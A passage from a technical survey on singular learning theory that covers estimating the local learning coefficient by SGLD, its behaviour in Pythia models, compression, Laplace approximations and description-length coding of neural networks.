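Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler stays too close to θ* and λ̂ is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors make λ̂ too high or the run fails. They recommend continuing the run until the loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean that λ̂ is much too low. A very tight tether is also a problem, because the samples then reflect the tether more than the loss.

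Choosing the inverse temperature nβ involves a similar compromise. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger value reduces the bias but makes the sampler move less, so the estimate is noisier. With a smaller value, the sampler may move to a different solution.

The formula assumes that θ* is a minimum, which is often false in the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate on a slope with no curvature. If the gradient has length g, the estimate is −(nβ)²r²g², which is negative and depends on the tether. Cai instead uses Imai's formula, which is based on the variance of the loss and does not need L(θ*). On the same slope it gives (nβ)²r²g², which also depends on the tether.

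Another difficulty with the variance formula is that losses on small batches vary even when the weights stay the same. Cai measured this noise by evaluating each sampled network on several batches. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, it made up 77.5% of the raw variance after 40 passes through the data. The estimate corrected for this noise rose between passes 40 and 100, whereas the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks.

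For most networks the true λ is unknown, so researchers check whether λ̂ changes in plausible ways. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish them. These results are useful evidence about relative values of λ̂, but they do not show that λ̂ ln n is the right number of nats.

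### What the estimate measures in Pythia-1B

Pythia is a family of openly released language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied the billion-parameter version. They found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the tether was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the tether. In one large set of runs, the loss was still rising in 90.5% of cases when sampling stopped.

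They therefore measured each attention head and feed-forward block separately, and used only changes small enough to preserve the predictions. Within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For a quadratic loss the estimate has a simple form,

λ̂ = ½ Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + α) = γ/2,

where sᵢ is nβ times the curvature of the loss in direction i and α = 1/r². This is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters. For the four directions in the earlier example, with sᵢ of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 and α = 1, the estimate is 1.2, whereas λ for a regular model with four parameters is 2. Multiplying nβ by ten raises the estimate to 1.5.

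In Pythia-1B there is no gap between large and small curvatures, so the estimate λ̂ never levels off. Over the upper part of the range that Ji and colleagues examined, a hundredfold increase in nβr² multiplied λ̂ by about 16. Higher powers in the loss contributed 0.03% of the estimate in a typical case. Near this trained network, λ̂ is therefore a temperature-dependent count of well-determined directions, and the singular theory adds almost nothing to MacKay's formula. Larger movements of the parameters did reveal higher powers, but they also changed the network's predictions.

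The count is still somewhat related to what the components do. Ji and colleagues switched off each of the 144 components while the model completed nested brackets. At the end of training, components with higher λ̂ tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether networks with a higher λ̂ are harder to compress. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. To quantise a model, they limited its weights to between −m and m and rounded each to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, choosing m to keep the loss low. They then found the fewest values for which the loss rose by no more than 0.5 nats per token. They chose this tolerance because the loss began to climb steeply at about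 that point.

For each model, the number of values needed rose linearly with λ̂ over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98. Urdshals and colleagues left out the checkpoints where the relation was not linear, so the R² does not apply to the whole run. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. Setting m to the largest weight instead of optimising it made the fits worse.

They also tried factorisation, which replaces a large weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. Models with a higher λ̂ mostly had to keep a larger share of their parameters to stay within the same tolerance. The exception was the largest model, where this share levelled off late in training while λ̂ kept rising. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with λ̂.

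These results show that λ̂ and resistance to compression often rise together during training. They are weaker evidence that one measures the other, because both rise with the number of training steps. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. A stricter test would compare networks trained for the same number of steps but with different λ̂.

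The theory also predicts a much smaller effect. Urdshals and colleagues derive that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the tolerance and d is the number of weights. With ε = 0.5, λ = 500 and a billion weights, this is 0.0000005 bits per weight, whereas going from 64 to 66 permitted values adds 0.04 bits. The formula leaves out a constant, which must account for nearly all the bits. Changes in λ̂ of a few hundred are far too small to explain the trend.

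One reason may be that the estimates are too low. Urdshals and colleagues found that β = 1/ln n was too small for stable sampling. They instead used nβ = 30 for every model, with chains of 100 or 200 steps. Their estimates were in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters, which they call unrealistic.

The tolerance also allows much more rounding than the shortest total message would use. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Over that much text, an extra 0.5 nats per token adds 27 gigabytes to the code for the data, while removing one bit from each of 6.9 billion weights saves less than one gigabyte.

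### Laplace estimates without the full matrix

The Laplace approximation estimates the cost directly in nats. Lau and colleagues object that its usual log-determinant term is undefined for networks. A Gaussian prior avoids this problem, because a direction with no curvature (sᵢ = 0) adds nothing to MacKay's penalty, ½ Σ ln(1 + sᵢ/α). The formula still treats the log posterior as quadratic in every direction and covers only one of its peaks.

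The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights. A common approximation replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, which requires only first derivatives and never has negative eigenvalues. The approximation also ignores interactions between layers and treats the matrix for each layer as a Kronecker product of two smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, this reduces 280 trillion entries to 71 million. The eigenvalues of the Kronecker product are products of the eigenvalues of the two smaller matrices, so the penalty is easy to compute.

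The approximation that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal entries of the curvature matrix, which treats every weight as independent. Suppose two weights have exactly the same effect on the output, each with a curvature of 100, and α = 1. The correct penalty for the pair is 2.65 nats, but the diagonal approximation gives 4.62 because it counts the same information twice. Ignoring interactions never lowers the penalty, so the approximation overstates it most in networks with many redundant weights.

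Ji and colleagues avoided storing the matrix. They repeatedly multiplied random vectors by it and inferred the distribution of its eigenvalues from the results, for every component at all 154 checkpoints. An independent calculation by sampling typically agreed to within about 2%. They also estimated λ for the eight attention heads in the first layer as a group. This estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum of the separate estimates, so interactions among these heads matter little.

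We can also use such a spectrum to tell when λ̂ ln n is a poor approximation to the penalty. For a quadratic loss, with the data at full weight (β = 1), λ̂ is the slope of MacKay's penalty against ln n. If this slope were constant, the penalty would grow like λ̂ ln n. If the slope grows like n^0.6, as the Pythia-1B measurements suggest over part of their range, so does the penalty. A model with very many weakly determined directions behaves this way, like the infinite sum of waves in an earlier example.

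### Coding the data in training order

Coding by prediction, as in the coin example, also works for a network and needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. The sender divides the data into blocks, encodes the first with a fixed code, and encodes each later block with the network trained on all the blocks before it. The receiver can repeat the training with the same random numbers, so the sender never transmits the weights. The total length of the encoded blocks is a real code length, even if the network is singular and gradient descent approximates the posterior very poorly.

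Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) to send the labels of two standard image datasets to a receiver who already had the images. They compared the method with a variational code, which transmits weights drawn from a fitted Gaussian and recovers the random bits used to choose them, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme.

| Code for the labels | Handwritten digits (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 photographs (kilobits) |
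|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 199 | 166 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Sequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks had far more parameters than there were labels, yet the sequential code for the digits was 2% as long as the uniform code. The variational code was longer because a simple Gaussian approximates a network's posterior poorly.

If the model is retrained for every block and each block doubles the amount of data, all the earlier runs together process no more data than the final one. Language models often need no retraining, because training usually uses each piece of text only once. The loss on each batch before the weights change is then the code length of that batch, and the sum of these losses over training is the sequential code length of the whole data set. The finished model's loss on the same text is only part of a code length, because the receiver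 would also need the weights.

The cost of learning is the area between the loss curve and the lowest loss the network could reach. Suppose the gap between them after t tokens is proportional to t^(−0.3), and is 0.1 nats after 300 billion tokens. The area is then about 43 billion nats, or 7.7 gigabytes. With λ = 500, λ ln n would be 13,000 nats, or about two kilobytes. These numbers are invented, but the loss of language models does fall roughly as a power of the amount of data. As long as that continues, λ ln n cannot describe the cost for any fixed λ.

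The length of a sequential code depends on the training procedure as well as the model. A bad learning rate makes the code longer even if the network could have learned the data easily. The measured length is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest code that the network allows, and the gap between them is unknown.

### Training on a description length

A description length can also serve as the training objective. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to minimise the description length of the network plus that of the data given the network. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short code and 1,117/50,000 has a long one. The usual penalties on weight size, L1 and L2, would be lower for the second number because it is smaller.

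The length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the best. Each network's task was to predict the next symbol in an artificial language. Every search started from a network that already did this perfectly, so the experiment tested whether the search would keep a correct solution under a given objective, not whether it could find one. The table gives the length of the final network in bits and how far its code length on test strings exceeded the optimum.

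| Language | Starting network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

Description length gave the best result in every row, but it did not always keep the perfect solution. For the brackets, the final network took 252 fewer bits to describe than the original and 9 more bits to encode the training data, so the approximate solution had the lower total. Reversing this would take nearly thirty times as much data. The network for the English fragment assigned zero probability to a symbol that could occur, so its true code length on the test strings was infinite. The 2.0% comes from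 replacing zeros with 10⁻¹⁰.

Much of the advantage came from limiting the growth of the network. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture and let only the weights change, every method stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on the first language. Gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty also moved away from the perfect solutions, but that comparison could not include description length. The method works for networks of a few hundred bits, but nobody has shown that a similar search is practical for a billion weights.

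### One solution and the whole model

Local estimates describe the parameter space around one solution, but the evidence averages over all parameter values. If we divide the parameter space into regions, the evidence is the sum of their contributions. The contribution of one region therefore gives a code length at least as long as the one from the full evidence.

λ̂ ln n leaves out part of even this local code length. The tether acts as a prior centred on θ*, which the sender knows only after seeing the data. If the real prior is ten times as wide as the tether, telling the receiver where the centre is could add up to about 2.3 nats per weight, or 2.3 billion nats for a billion weights. The true amount is smaller if many other centres would do equally well, but λ̂ gives no way to tell how many there are.

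Solutions that compute the same function can also have different coefficients. Muta and Imaizumi give formulas for a linear network with three weight matrices whose output is always zero. With five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output, λ is 1 if only the last matrix is zero, 3/2 if only the middle one is, and 5/2 if only the first one is. The coefficient of the whole model is the smallest, 1. At a million observations, the leading term is therefore 13.8 nats, but even a perfect measurement of λ at a solution where only the first matrix is zero would give 34.5.

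The theory also does not predict which solution gradient descent will find. In Bayesian learning, when data are plentiful and solutions fit equally well, those with a low λ hold most of the posterior probability. Gradient descent follows a path from a random starting point and may stop at a different solution. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the link between λ and what a network tends to learn is proved only for Bayesian learning. They suspect that it also holds for gradient descent, and their ResNet18 results are consistent with this.

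Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. λ measures what is simple for a particular model, so the explanation is circular. Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1:

f(x) = θ⁸f₁(x) + (1 − θ⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random table of values. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the random table has λ = 1/16, because θ can move a long way from zero before θ⁸ becomes noticeable. This model learns the table more cheaply. They reply that the weights of a real network act more like the code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so a low λ may go with simplicity there, but they offer this as a conjecture.

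They also defend the local focus. λ̂ can distinguish between two trained networks with the same architecture, which a measure for the whole class of functions cannot do. For that purpose, λ̂ only has to rank the networks correctly, which is a weaker requirement than giving the right code length.

Muta and Imaizumi offer support that does not depend on Bayesian learning. Near a parameter θ₀ with the lowest possible expected loss, they prove that with high probability the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

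96 √(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here δ is the radius of the neighbourhood, B is the largest possible loss, L and C are constants of the model, and η is a margin that sets the probability. The bound holds for any training method that ends in the neighbourhood, and it does not contain the number of parameters.

The bound is too loose to use on real networks. With λ = 100, L = B = 1 and a million observations, the first term is 1.36, which is more than the largest possible loss. Bringing it below 0.1 takes 184 million observations. The proof uses the number of directions with positive curvature and replaces it at the end with its upper limit, 2λ, so counting those directions would give a tighter bound.

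The proof also assumes that the model contains the best possible predictor and that the loss is analytic. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a corner at zero, violate the second assumption. In small experiments with a smooth activation, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large curvatures, as the theory predicts. The results with ReLU did not clearly support this prediction.
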